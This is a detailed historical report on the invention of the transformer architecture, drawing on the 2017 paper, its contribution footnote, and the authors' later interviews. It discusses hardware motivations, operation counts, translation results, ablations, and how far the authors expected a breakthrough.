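# How the authors of "Attention Is All You Need" describe the transformer's invention

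## What did the eight authors invent, and who did what?

The transformer is a type of neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Most of today's large language models are transformers. Eight researchers at Google introduced the design in June 2017, in a paper about machine translation. In alphabetical order, they were Aidan Gomez, Llion Jones, Łukasz Kaiser, Niki Parmar, Illia Polosukhin, Noam Shazeer, Jakob Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani. *Attention Is All You Need* reported that their larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. BLEU scores machine translations by their overlap with human translations.

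The transformer may have lifted AI well above its earlier trend (the discontinuity reading), or it may have been one improvement in a steady series, and other researchers would soon have found it (the incremental reading). The authors' memories can help us choose between these readings, but only once we know what they built and who did which part.

### From reading in order to attention

Before 2017 the leading networks for language were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and must keep whatever it will need later in a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. It computes each new state from the previous state and the current item, so it cannot start on the tenth word before it has finished the ninth. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, is an RNN with gates that control what enters the state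 and what stays in it. It retains information longer than a plain RNN and was the usual choice for language until the transformer.

In *Transformer*, an August post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) illustrated the problem with RNNs using the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." Whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution depends on the last word. An RNN working from left to right processes "river" four steps after "bank" and can't settle the meaning until then. Earlier research had found that, roughly, the more such steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it. Processing words in order also makes poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once.

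Attention lets a network weigh other items by their relevance to the one it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio brought it into machine translation in 2014. Their network was still recurrent, but it could draw on the whole source sentence while producing each word of the translation, instead of relying on one final state.

Self-attention is attention among the items of a single sequence. In Uszkoreit's sentence, the network compares "bank" with every other word and scores each one. It turns the scores into weights, takes the weighted average of the words' representations, and passes the result through a small additional network to get a new representation of "bank". If "river" received a weight of 0.6, it would contribute more than half of that average in one step, no matter how far it was from "bank".

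The 2017 paper does this with three vectors per word, called the query, the key and the value. The score of one word for another is the dot product of the first word's query with the second word's key. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and *d*ₖ is the number of components in each key vector. Dot products tend to get larger as the vectors gain components. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d*ₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make the training signal passing through softmax almost vanish, so they used the division to keep the scores in a moderate range.

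Their network runs eight of these operations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. They called this multi-head attention. A single head averages everything it attends to into one result, whereas eight can capture different relations in the sentence. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would come out alike. The authors therefore added to each word a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that marks its position.

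### What they removed and what they kept

The transformer removed both recurrence and convolution. Convolution slides a small filter along the sequence, and rival designs of the time, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used it to avoid reading word by word.

The transformer kept much of the design of earlier translation models. It still had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. Each half was a stack of six layers. Ordinary feed-forward layers between the attention steps processed each position separately. The network also used residual connections and layer normalisation, two existing techniques that make deep networks easier to train. The decoder still produced its output one word at a time, so dropping recurrence helped more with training and reading the source sentence than with writing the translation.

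Self-attention also existed before the paper. Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier uses in reading comprehension, summarisation and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Uszkoreit co-wrote one of the entailment papers, from 2016, which used attention without a recurrent network. Dot-product attention existed too, but without the division by √*d*ₖ. The paper therefore makes the narrow claim that the transformer was, to the authors' knowledge, the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone, with no RNN or convolution. This is consistent with either reading, since a small change in a model's components may still have a large effect on what it can do.

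### The contribution footnote

A footnote on the paper's first page describes who did what. It begins, "Equal contribution. Listing order is random," but later writers have sometimes singled out one author. Vaswani's name comes first by chance, yet NVIDIA called him the "lead author" in a photo caption in its report on a 2024 event with the authors. An article by 龙玥 (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn appeared under a headline in which Shazeer is hailed as the father of the transformer.

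"Attention Is All You Need" credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace RNNs with self-attention and starting the effort to test the idea.

Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models. According to the footnote, Vaswani also had a crucial part in every aspect of the work.

Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position signal, and "became the other person involved in nearly every detail". The word "became" suggests that he joined after the work had started. If so, the first models that Vaswani and Polosukhin built probably lacked some of what people now mean by a transformer, and there is no clear answer to who built the first one.

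Parmar designed, built, tuned and evaluated a great many variants of the model, in both the original code and tensor2tensor, the software library that replaced it. Jones also tried new variants, and was responsible for the original code, for making the trained model run efficiently, and for the visualisations of what it attends to. Kaiser and Gomez spent long days working on tensor2tensor, which according to the footnote greatly improved the results and sped up everyone's research.

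The paper came out of two Google groups, Google Research and the deep learning group Google Brain. On the title page, Parmar, Uszkoreit and Jones gave their affiliation as Google Research, where Polosukhin had also worked. Gomez, then a 20-year-old intern at Google Brain, was listed under the University of Toronto. Later retellings blur these differences. VentureBeat, for example, described all eight as a team at Google Brain.

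All eight authors had to accept this credit note, and it is generous to each of them, using the word "countless" twice. It is still the best single piece of evidence on who did what, because they wrote it in 2017, before the paper was famous, and any of them could have objected. The conference version from that December, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues' *Attention is All you Need*, has the same wording.

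### Origin stories told later

In an interview for The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer recalls that several things about LSTMs frustrated him, especially computational problems. Then he overheard colleagues in a hallway saying, "Let's replace LSTMs with attention." His answer was "Heck yeah!" The interview must date from 2020 or 2021, since he discusses the language model GPT-3 and was still at Google. When he told the story again on stage in 2024, the colleagues were talking about replacing RNNs with convolution or attention, according to BlockTempo's Chinese translation.

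The difference is small but matters a little for the history. The colleagues had already settled on an answer in the earlier account, but were still considering two in the later one. Both accounts agree with the footnote on the main point, that others proposed dropping recurrence and Shazeer joined them.

NBC Chicago, carrying a CNBC report of June 2024, says Polosukhin went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch to build what "may have been the very first transformer". The "may" is warranted, because the footnote lists Vaswani first for that work, with Polosukhin beside him. In Recall's *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google*, a machine-made summary of CNBC's video and so a weak source, Polosukhin credits Uszkoreit with the idea of using attention to answer questions by reading a whole document at once. Polosukhin then quickly built a prototype, according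 to the summary. This account fits the footnote well. It also fits what Polosukhin said on stage in 2024, according to BlockTempo, that a product which really read search results needed a model able to process large numbers of documents quickly.

Polosukhin was also the first of the eight to leave Google, in 2017, to found the company Near. By the December conference, he was listed with a private email address and a note that he had done the work while at Google Research. He is therefore a good source on the first models but a less reliable one on anything the team changed after he left.

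An early design document was titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various ..." and included a picture of six characters from the *Transformers* toy and cartoon franchise. Uszkoreit chose the name because he liked the sound of the word. Steven Levy described the document in a March 2024 feature for Wired, but the text of the feature was not available for this reference. A document from the time would normally be better evidence than anyone's memory, but a secondhand report of its title and picture is only weak evidence. It does suggest that the team had the name, and self-attention as the core of the plan, before it had the finished design.

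### Who has spoken, and from what position

The sources from 2017 are the paper and Uszkoreit's blog post. The paper changed slightly during the year. The abstract in the conference's online catalogue gives a BLEU score of 27.5 for English-to-German translation, while the conference paper gives 28.4, presumably because the team kept improving the model after submitting the paper.

The largest piece of later testimony is a panel that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, hosted in March 2024 at GTC, the company's annual developer conference, in San Jose. The session listing, NVIDIA's *Transforming AI* (2024), announced all eight authors, but Parmar was unable to attend. The other seven shared a stage for the first time.

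NVIDIA and VentureBeat each quote a handful of their remarks there in English. BlockTempo has most of the conversation, but in Chinese, and it is unreliable about who was speaking. At one point it attributes to Gomez, who runs a language-model company, a description of a Palo Alto laboratory full of robots and people in lab coats working on proteins and mRNA. That laboratory is clearly Uszkoreit's. BlockTempo is a good source for the general course of the discussion, but exact words or attributions that rest on it alone may be wrong.

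Some of the eight have given many more later interviews than others. Besides the CNBC interview, Polosukhin discussed his part in the transformer on two podcasts, Software Engineering Daily (*Building Open Infrastructure for AI with Illia Polosukhin*) and TWIML AI (*The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin*, 2025). The record is thinnest for Parmar. *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), written for the university where she and Vaswani met, quotes her, but her one remark there about the paper describes what the design does (it computes over all the words in parallel and relates any two of them), not how the team arrived at it. Her account of that process would be useful because she did much of the building and testing of variants, and would be well placed to say how much of the design came from trying things out. The article also quotes Vaswani, but NVIDIA's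 report of the panel quotes neither him nor Kaiser, so their part in that discussion depends on the Chinese text.

The speakers also had commercial interests. By March 2024 all eight had left Google, and seven had founded companies, most of them in AI. Shazeer ran Character.AI, Gomez ran Cohere, and Uszkoreit ran Inceptive, which applies AI to biology. Vaswani and Parmar had started Essential AI, Jones had started Sakana AI, and Polosukhin had started Near, whose main product was a blockchain. Kaiser was on the technical staff of OpenAI. A founder who raises money partly on the strength of this paper has little reason to play it down. Their host, Huang, had even less reason, since Nvidia sells the chips that transformers run on. He told the audience that "everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment".

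However, VentureBeat reported that Gomez told the panel the world needs something better than transformers, and that Jones said the industry was stuck on the original model. Both had companies that would gain if investors expected a successor. Some of the eight have changed employers since. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In June 2026, 龙玥 reported, he left again, this time for OpenAI, to work on new architectures as well as the transformer. By that month, Nvidia had hired Vaswani, together with Essential AI.

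## What do the authors say about parallel hardware and trial and error?

Of the eight authors, Shazeer has explained most fully why the team wanted to get rid of recurrence, mainly in terms of computer chips. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of learned weights (weight matrices). The chip must fetch each weight from memory before using it. Shazeer told The Batch that on today's hardware, moving data is slow compared with arithmetic.

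### The data-movement argument

A network that represents each word by 512 numbers might multiply them by a 512-by-512 matrix, which holds 262,144 weights. If the chip is working on a single word, it fetches every weight and uses it once. Shazeer estimates that the chip then spends 99 percent of its time reading the matrix. This fits his earlier statement in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) that a modern chip's capacity for arithmetic can be a hundred times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data. If fetching a weight takes a hundred times as long as multiplying by it, reading takes up about 99 percent of the total time.

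The remedy is to use each weight many times per fetch, by reading the matrix once and applying it to, say, a hundred words. An RNN reads one word at a time, so it has to take those words from a hundred different sentences and process the sentences in parallel. But training requires the chip to store intermediate results for every word of every sentence in the batch. These results fill up the memory, and Shazeer complained that this limits both the size of the model and the length of the sequences.

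During training, a transformer has the whole sequence available from the start, so it can process all the words of a sentence each time it reads the weights from memory. With a batch of eight 50-word sentences, each weight is used for 400 words per read, compared with eight in an RNN. *FiDO* (2022), a paper on speeding up one type of transformer, likewise explains that the sequence length in effect multiplies the batch size during training.

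Shazeer gave this account three or four years after the event, but the 2017 documents suggest that it is mostly not hindsight. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that recurrence rules out parallelism within a training example, and that this matters most for long sequences, because limited memory restricts how many examples fit in a batch. This matches the second half of Shazeer's argument, but the paper doesn't mention the first half, about the overhead of reading weights. Uszkoreit wrote in his August 2017 post that the transformer was a much better fit for modern hardware and sped up training by as much as ten times. In the remark that Dawson quotes, Parmar put parallel computation first of the paper's two important components.

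According to BlockTempo, Uszkoreit gave a more practical reason at the 2024 panel. Google was producing training data much faster than it could train its most advanced networks on it, he said, and simpler networks without recurrence usually did better on that much data just because they trained faster. BlockTempo also reports Vaswani saying he learned from Shazeer that matrix multiplication is a good idea.

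In 2025 Shazeer applied the argument to the whole field, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that "the algorithms are following the hardware", and that deep learning took off roughly because arithmetic had become so much easier for chips than moving data. Multiplying two matrices with *N* rows and *N* columns takes about *N*³ operations on about *N*² numbers. Doubling *N* gives the chip eight times the arithmetic on four times the data, so large matrix multiplications keep it busy. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, added that the hardware had changed too. Google built its own chips, called TPUs, for this kind of arithmetic and then wanted algorithms that would exploit them.

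If Shazeer is right, every laboratory with similar chips had the same reason to replace RNNs, and the 2017 paper supports this. Besides ByteNet and ConvS2S, it names a third convolutional design meant to reduce sequential computation, the Extended Neural GPU, from a paper Kaiser had co-written. The hardware argument therefore explains why people wanted to replace RNNs, but not why attention replaced them.

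### Counting the operations

Kaiser described the trade-off differently in an October 2025 talk, which OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025) reproduces. An RNN, he said, has a constant amount of memory and processes words one at a time, doing a constant amount of work on each. A transformer keeps something for every word it has read, so its memory grows with the number of words, *n*. Each word can attend to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with *n*². But the transformer has no state to pass from one word to the next, and "at least in training" it can process all *n* words at the same time.

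Kaiser considers the extra memory and computation a benefit because they make the model more powerful, and he says parallelism makes that power practical to use. His account, which starts from what the model can compute, is compatible with Shazeer's, which starts from the chip.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the layer types in a table. Here are their formulas, with values for a sentence of 50 words, 512 components in each word's representation (*d* = 512), and a convolution filter three words wide (*k* = 3).

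| Layer type | Operations | With *n* = 50, *d* = 512 | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | 1.28 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | 13.1 million | 50 | 50 |
| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | 39.3 million | 1 | about 4 |

The formulas give rates of growth and ignore constant factors, so the numbers are useful only for rough comparison. The last column is the number of steps it takes for information to get from one word to another. For convolution, that number is for a stack of layers whose filters skip over positions.

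The first row, for self-attention, multiplies Kaiser's *n*² by *d*, a factor he left out. Recurrence multiplies *n* by *d*². For a 50-word sentence, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. The two need the same number at 512 words, and at 5,000 words self-attention needs nearly ten times as many. Kaiser's comparison therefore describes long texts well, but "Attention Is All You Need" was about translating sentences. For very long sequences, it suggested letting each word attend only to nearby words.

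The tenfold saving on short sentences is somewhat misleading, though, because the paper's table omits four calculations. An attention layer has to compute a query, a key and a value for each word before comparing them, and it transforms the combined result afterwards. Each of these calculations takes *n* · *d*² operations, or 13.1 million in the example. Shazeer included them in 2019 and found that they dominate whenever the sequence is no longer than *d*. The table also omits a constant for recurrent layers, since a standard LSTM layer takes 8 · *n* · *d*² operations. In a full count, neither design has a large advantage in arithmetic. The transformer's clear advantage is that it needs only one sequential step, while the recurrent layer needs 50.

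*The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper with Jones and Parmar among its authors, supports this with a direct measurement. The team built an improved RNN, RNMT+, and compared it with the big transformer, which had almost the same number of weights. For sentences of length 50, the RNN needed 28.1 billion operations per forward pass and the transformer 31.2 billion. Yet the transformer processed 50 training examples per second on each GPU (the graphics chip most researchers use to train neural networks), while the RNN processed only 30. By these figures, the transformer performed nearly twice as many operations per second on each chip. That is good evidence for Shazeer's argument, though the gain is well short of the factor of ten in Uszkoreit's post.

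### Why generating text is still sequential

The transformer can be trained in parallel because the training data includes the correct translation. The decoder receives the whole correct German sentence and predicts every word at once, while a mask stops each position from attending to later words. In actual use, the model has no correct sentence to work from. Each word it produces affects the next, so it has to produce them in order, as an RNN does. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their research goals.

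Shazeer measured the difference two years later on one of Google's TPUs. The model took 1.7 microseconds per token (a word or piece of a word) to read the source sentences and 46 microseconds per token to write the translations, about 27 times as long. Writing a sequence takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether the model works in parallel or step by step, but working step by step requires more memory traffic. At every step, the decoder reloads the keys and values of all the earlier tokens and uses them for just one new token.

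So the growing memory that Kaiser praised slows the transformer at this stage, and an RNN's small fixed state would be an advantage. To speed up writing, Shazeer let all the attention heads share a single set of keys and values. This cut the time to 3.8 microseconds per token and hardly changed translation quality. But in 2024 Gomez was still complaining to VentureBeat about the transformer's inefficient use of memory and the expense of very long contexts.

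### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours to train and the big model three and a half days. Their paper compares both with the best earlier systems, including Google's LSTM translator GNMT and a mixture-of-experts network that Shazeer had helped develop. That network uses only some of its parts for each word. In the table, an ensemble is a system that combines the predictions of several separately trained models, and compute is given in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

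| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The authors wrote that the transformer got better scores "at a fraction of the training cost". For translation into French, this is true of the big model, which took less than a fifth as much computation to train as any of these rivals. For German, it is true of the big model only in comparison with ensembles. The big model took as much computation as GNMT, slightly more than the mixture of experts and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. The base model is better evidence for German, since it beat every earlier system with about a third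 of the computation ConvS2S used. In French, however, it scored below all of them.

The French score is uncertain because the abstract and the results table give 41.8, while the text of the results section gives 41.0. The lower figure would still beat every earlier single model, but not the best ensembles.

The authors estimated these amounts of computation from training time instead of counting operations. They multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's speed, which for the P100 was 9.5 trillion operations per second. Twelve hours on eight P100s gives the base model's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This method counts the time an RNN's chips spend waiting for data as computation. It is a sensible way to measure the resources a laboratory needs, but it can't distinguish a model that needs less arithmetic from one that wastes less time. In his post, Uszkoreit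 claimed that the transformer needs less computation and fits the hardware better, but the paper's figures don't establish the first claim.

Dropping recurrence may have contributed little to the improvement in quality. Chen and colleagues gave their RNN several of the newer techniques, including multi-head attention and layer normalisation, and it slightly outscored the big transformer, by 41.00 to 40.73 in French and 28.49 to 27.94 in German. But the RNN needed 32 GPUs to train in about the time the transformer took on 16. This suggests that the transformer's lasting advantage over a good RNN, at least for translation in 2018, was training speed. Some of the techniques came from the transformer, so the test doesn't show that RNNs would have improved this much without it.

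Chen and colleagues also combined each design's encoder with the other's decoder. A transformer encoder with an RNN decoder scored 41.12 on translation into French, while an RNN encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. The transformer was better at encoding the source text, and the RNN was better at producing the translation.

Kaiser cites a different result, on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), as a sign that transformers learn from less data. He said in the 2025 talk that they beat RNNs at this by a lot. The transformer scored 91.3 out of 100 after training on about 40,000 sentences, while an earlier general-purpose RNN that Kaiser helped build scored 88.3. But a specialised RNN-based parser scored 91.7 with the same training data, so his claim holds only for RNNs without a built-in grammar.

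### Removing parts to see what happened

Fast training also made it easier to experiment, since a team can try many versions of a model that trains in 12 hours. At the 2024 panel, Jones described the tests, called ablations, that led to the paper's title. According to NVIDIA's report, he said the team had recently begun throwing away parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and "to our surprise it started ...".

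In BlockTempo's more detailed Chinese text, Jones says that removing all the convolutions helped a good deal. Vaswani adds that the team had begun with a bare framework, put convolutions in and later took them out. The team set out to drop recurrence, as Uszkoreit had proposed from the start, but if this account is right, it dropped convolution because the model did better without it.

The team could not have chosen between attention and convolution on the hardware argument alone, because a convolutional layer also processes all positions in one step. Attention does have a shorter path between distant words, which the paper gives as a reason to prefer it. But if the team had been sure of this reason, they probably would not have tried adding convolutions.

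The published ablation table can't confirm the story. Vaswani and colleagues report about 20 variations on the base model, scored on a separate German test set where the base model got 25.8 BLEU. Most change the size of some part of the model. Using a single attention head lowered the score by 0.9 points and using 32 lowered it by 0.4, so eight was a good number, although 16 did equally well. Using two layers instead of six lowered the score by 2.1 points. Leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered it by 1.2.

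No row in the table adds convolution or recurrence back, and none removes the feed-forward layers. By the paper's dimensions, those layers hold about 25 million of the base model's 65 million weights, more than the attention layers do. The published tests therefore don't fully support the title. Jones's and Vaswani's accounts of convolution rely on memory, and Vaswani's also relies on a translation, but the two accounts agree.

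Chen and colleagues removed components from both the big transformer and their RNN. Without multi-head attention, the transformer lost 0.9 points in French and the RNN lost about 0.6. Neither model could be trained without layer normalisation, so both depended on this older technique at least as much as on multi-head attention.

The paper also describes some choices that the team reached by reasoning. They preferred dot-product attention to an older kind, additive attention, because fast matrix-multiplication code could run it. Earlier tests had found that additive attention gave better results when the keys were large, so Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √*d*ₖ to correct this. They also chose the fixed position signal on the hypothesis that it would make relative positions easy to learn. When they tried learned positions instead, the score changed by only 0.1.

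Garfinkle (2024), in *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI*, asked Shazeer why large language models work. He answered that nobody really understands it, and that this is "a very experimental science", more like alchemy or medieval chemistry. He said researchers have intuitions, some good and some bad, and try to scale up whatever seems to work. He was talking about language models in 2024, so the remark is only indirect evidence about a translation model in 2017. He also told Patel that even a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to work has about a 2 percent chance of working.

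His alchemy remark makes it hard to believe that he had a worked-out theory of the transformer in 2017, but it doesn't conflict with his faith in the hardware argument. He told The Batch that in his first few years in deep learning he wasted a lot of time on ideas that could never have worked, because they were computationally inefficient. Understanding the hardware helped him rule out such ideas, but he still had to test the others. The transformer seems to have been developed in much the same way. The team planned to use parallelism and self-attention, and ran experiments to choose the number of heads and decide whether to remove convolution.

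According to BlockTempo, Kaiser also told the panel that the team missed its original goal, which was to model how a text develops through repeated editing. The "Iterative" in the title of the early design document may refer to this goal. The published model writes each word once, from left to right, without revising it.

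## Did the authors expect a breakthrough?

A "breakthrough" could mean at least three things: a better translation system, a general architecture (one design that works on text, images, sound and other kinds of data), or systems as capable as today's chatbots. An author could have expected any one of these without the others, and some of the authors' statements only seem to conflict because they are about different ones.

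### What they wrote in 2017

"Attention Is All You Need" is almost entirely about translation, but its parsing test shows that Vaswani and colleagues were already thinking beyond it. They ran the test to find out whether the design would work on another task. They did little tuning for it and wrote that the model performed "surprisingly well", better than every earlier parser except one. Their results table lists two that did better, with scores of 93.0 and 93.3 against 92.7 for the best transformer.

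"Attention Is All You Need" ends with its authors "excited about the future of attention-based models". They planned to try inputs and outputs other than text, and to study restricted forms of attention that could handle images, audio and video. Most papers end with some plans, so the excitement is weak evidence. The plan for restricted attention is better evidence, because it shows they had thought about images long enough to see that computation would be an obstacle, since it grows as *n*² for an input of *n* items. A 50-word sentence needs 2,500 comparisons between words, while a picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs about a million if each pixel counts as one item.

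When Uszkoreit published his blog post on 31 August, the team had "already started" applying the transformer to images and video, but his main claim was only that the design was particularly well suited to understanding language. He also compared the transformer with Google Translate on two English sentences, one in which "it" referred to an animal and one in which it referred to a street. French needs a different gender for each. The transformer translated both correctly, while Google Translate at the time did not.

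Neither text mentions a system that people could talk to or ask to write whatever they wanted. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that bigger models are better, "as expected", but their biggest had only 213 million weights. According to the figure Shazeer gave The Batch, OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which came out three years later. That is about 13,000 times as many as the biggest 2017 model took. Nothing in the 2017 texts suggests that the authors expected anyone to train a transformer on that scale so soon.

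### A better translation system

The team was not confident at the start, judging by Uszkoreit's account in "The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine", a 2025 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*. Polosukhin, who managed a good part of Uszkoreit's organisation, had decided to leave Google but had to wait some months for his co-founder. He handed his team to another manager and had nothing to lose. Uszkoreit describes the attitude as "let's try this crazy shit" and believes it made the people who joined early more willing to commit fully to the project.

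It then took many months, he says, for the model to look like more than a curiosity. At some point it beat every other single model on one translation task. He thinks the whole team realised it was special when it led on several tasks with only about a tenth of the training computation. (In the published figures, the model combines a saving that large with a better score only when compared with ensembles.) The model was also still improving quickly, which persuaded him that the result was real. He adds that by the time they properly published the paper, one GPU could match what had taken eight, though the paper describes only the runs on eight.

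So by this account they expected a better translation system before they published, but only because they had already built one. In a talk, *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (TED Talks Daily, 2026), Jones recalls that the idea came from lunch conversations and whiteboard scribbles, and that management didn't press the team to publish or to "push a certain number up". When they felt they had a good idea, they were free to work on it, but he doesn't say how good they thought it was.

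Google began using transformers in Google Translate in 2018, and Polosukhin told CNBC that this was a "massive improvement", according to NBC Chicago. The hope for better translation came true within about a year. Polosukhin was describing the result, not what he had expected, and his own interest had been in answering questions from documents.

### An architecture for many kinds of data

Vaswani described the most ambitious aim, telling Dawson in March 2023, "For me, personally, I was seeking a universal model." He meant a single model that would combine all kinds of data and exchange information between them, as the human brain does. Dawson writes that ChatGPT wasn't necessarily his goal when he started working on the transformer in 2016.

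Vaswani wanted a universal model, meaning one network that could do everything. That goes further than a general architecture, which lets a laboratory use the same design for images and speech but train a separate network for each. The 2017 paper reports only the weaker kind of generality, since the team trained separate networks for German translation, French translation and parsing.

Another paper offers better support for Vaswani. In June 2017 all of the eight except Polosukhin published *One Model To Learn Them All*, for which they trained a single network on translation, parsing, speech recognition, image recognition and image captioning. So Vaswani did have this ambition at the time, and others on the team shared it. But the network combined attention with convolution and a mixture of experts. If the team had already been convinced that the transformer was the universal model, they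 would presumably have used it.

"That North Star, it was there on day zero," Gomez said at the March 2024 panel, according to NVIDIA. "That" refers to the preceding sentence, where NVIDIA's writer explains that the team wanted models able to process every type of data, including biological data. Gomez may well have joined after the project began, since his credited work was on tensor2tensor, which replaced the original code. If so, he was partly repeating what colleagues had told him.

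Uszkoreit was more specific on What's Your Problem?, where he said that by the December 2017 conference the team had early models that generated images, though not yet very well, and prototypes that worked on genomic data and protein structure. He said they then concentrated on computer vision. His August 2017 post supports his claim about images. Neither that post nor the paper mentions biology, which is now his company's business, so the rest of his account still needs support from a document written at the time.

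Kaiser wanted a different kind of generality. In his October 2025 talk for OpenAI, he said his first motivation was to find a model that was computationally more powerful than an RNN and at least as easy to train. He added that this is how he thinks about it "now, a decade later", and that other researchers don't always use these terms. But his interest seems to predate the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* cites his 2016 paper with Ilya Sutskever, *Neural GPUs learn algorithms*, and another from that year with Samy Bengio, *Can active memory replace attention?*, so he was looking into alternatives to attention a year before the transformer.

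### Systems like today's chatbots

None of the eight claims to have foreseen what the transformer would lead to, and Gomez has denied it most strongly. In 2023 he told TIME that he would be lying if he claimed "any appreciation for what was to come". In a CNBC interview published by NBC San Diego as *Aidan Gomez helped invent the transformer at Google* (probably from mid-2024, since it puts his company's value at $5 billion), he said nobody working in the field back then could have foreseen today's capabilities. He had thought he might see them at the end of his career, "maybe in like 40 years".

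This is compatible with his remark about the North Star, which was about the kinds of data the team wanted a model to handle, while the CNBC remark was about how well models would perform and how soon. In 2017 he could have hoped that one design would translate sentences, label photographs and transcribe speech, each a little better than the best specialised system, and still have expected no machine to hold a long conversation before 2057. He could also have called the goal a North Star without expecting to reach it.

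Gomez's account is good evidence of what he expected himself, but his claim about the whole field is harder to accept. Kaiser recalled in his talk that when deep RNNs began to work well, in 2014, some people thought they might be "the last model we need" and would solve everything. Those people were wrong about RNNs, but they evidently didn't think that very capable systems were 40 years away. Scientific American reported in 2023 that language models' ability to do tasks they were not trained for had surprised even researchers who were sceptical of the hype, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said the models had "challenged my views". This is weak support for Gomez's claim, because we would expect sceptics to be surprised.

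Shazeer may have been one of the optimists. In 2020 or 2021, after GPT-3, he told The Batch that predicting the next word is "AI-complete", meaning so hard that solving it would amount to building a general AI. He also saw no end in sight to the gains from making language models bigger. If he already believed this in 2017, he had reason to expect a great deal from a better language model, but the interview doesn't show when he came to believe it.

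In the same interview he said he was "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for new tasks. He said it had taken off with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A laboratory could pay once for a large training run and then adapt the model cheaply to many problems. Today's chatbots depend on this, and it was the step that did most to turn a translation model into a general tool. His surprise is easy to believe, because Vaswani and colleagues cited earlier work that used self-attention to learn sentence representations for use across tasks but announced no plan to reuse their own models that way.

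Uszkoreit says he could see by 2018 or 2019 that something really exciting was happening. While Gomez was surprised by what the models can do, Uszkoreit is still surprised that ChatGPT, which in his view didn't go far beyond language models from a few years earlier, suddenly became the fastest-growing consumer product ever.

Google filed patents but let the team publish, which fits with low expectations of a product. Uszkoreit attributes the openness mainly to a belief that progress benefits everyone. He adds that the research groups were unusually separate from the product groups, and that Google may not yet have been treating this kind of work like its earlier trade secrets. Google would probably have been more careful if it had foreseen ChatGPT. However, this is only weak evidence of what the eight authors expected, because they didn't set company policy.

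### How far hindsight may have changed their memories

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes the authors' recollections of a grand aim less reliable, especially as all of them date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is how the main recollections compare with the evidence from 2017:

| Expectation | Who recalled it, and when | What he recalled | Evidence from 2017 |
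|---|---|---|---|
| Better translation | Uszkoreit, What's Your Problem?, July 2025 | Confidence came with the scores | Consistent with the results, though he overstates the saving |
| General architecture | Vaswani, Dawson, March 2023 | He sought one model for all data | Good, from *One Model To Learn Them All* |
| General architecture | Gomez, NVIDIA, March 2024 | The aim was there from day zero | Good for June 2017, weak for the start |
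| General architecture | Kaiser, OpenAI, October 2025 | He wanted a more powerful model that could still learn | Some, from his earlier papers |
| Chatbot-level systems | Shazeer, The Batch, 2020 or 2021 | Transfer learning surprised him | Consistent: no plan to reuse trained models |
| Chatbot-level systems | Gomez, NBC San Diego, about mid-2024 | Nobody foresaw them | Consistent for the team, no evidence for the field |

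The claim that the team had the wider aim from "day zero" is weakly supported. The paper and the post show what the team wanted once the transformer worked, and good results could have widened its goals by then. Only the early design document, whose title included "Various Tasks", could show that the wider aim came first, and this report has only a secondhand account of it.

Hindsight bias tends to make people remember an outcome as more expected than it was, which is a reason to trust memories of surprise more. But speakers can also benefit from saying they were surprised. Gomez sells language models to businesses, and it helps him if customers believe that the technology is 40 years ahead of schedule. Shazeer's statement of surprise is the most trustworthy of these, because he made it before ChatGPT existed and while he still worked at Google.

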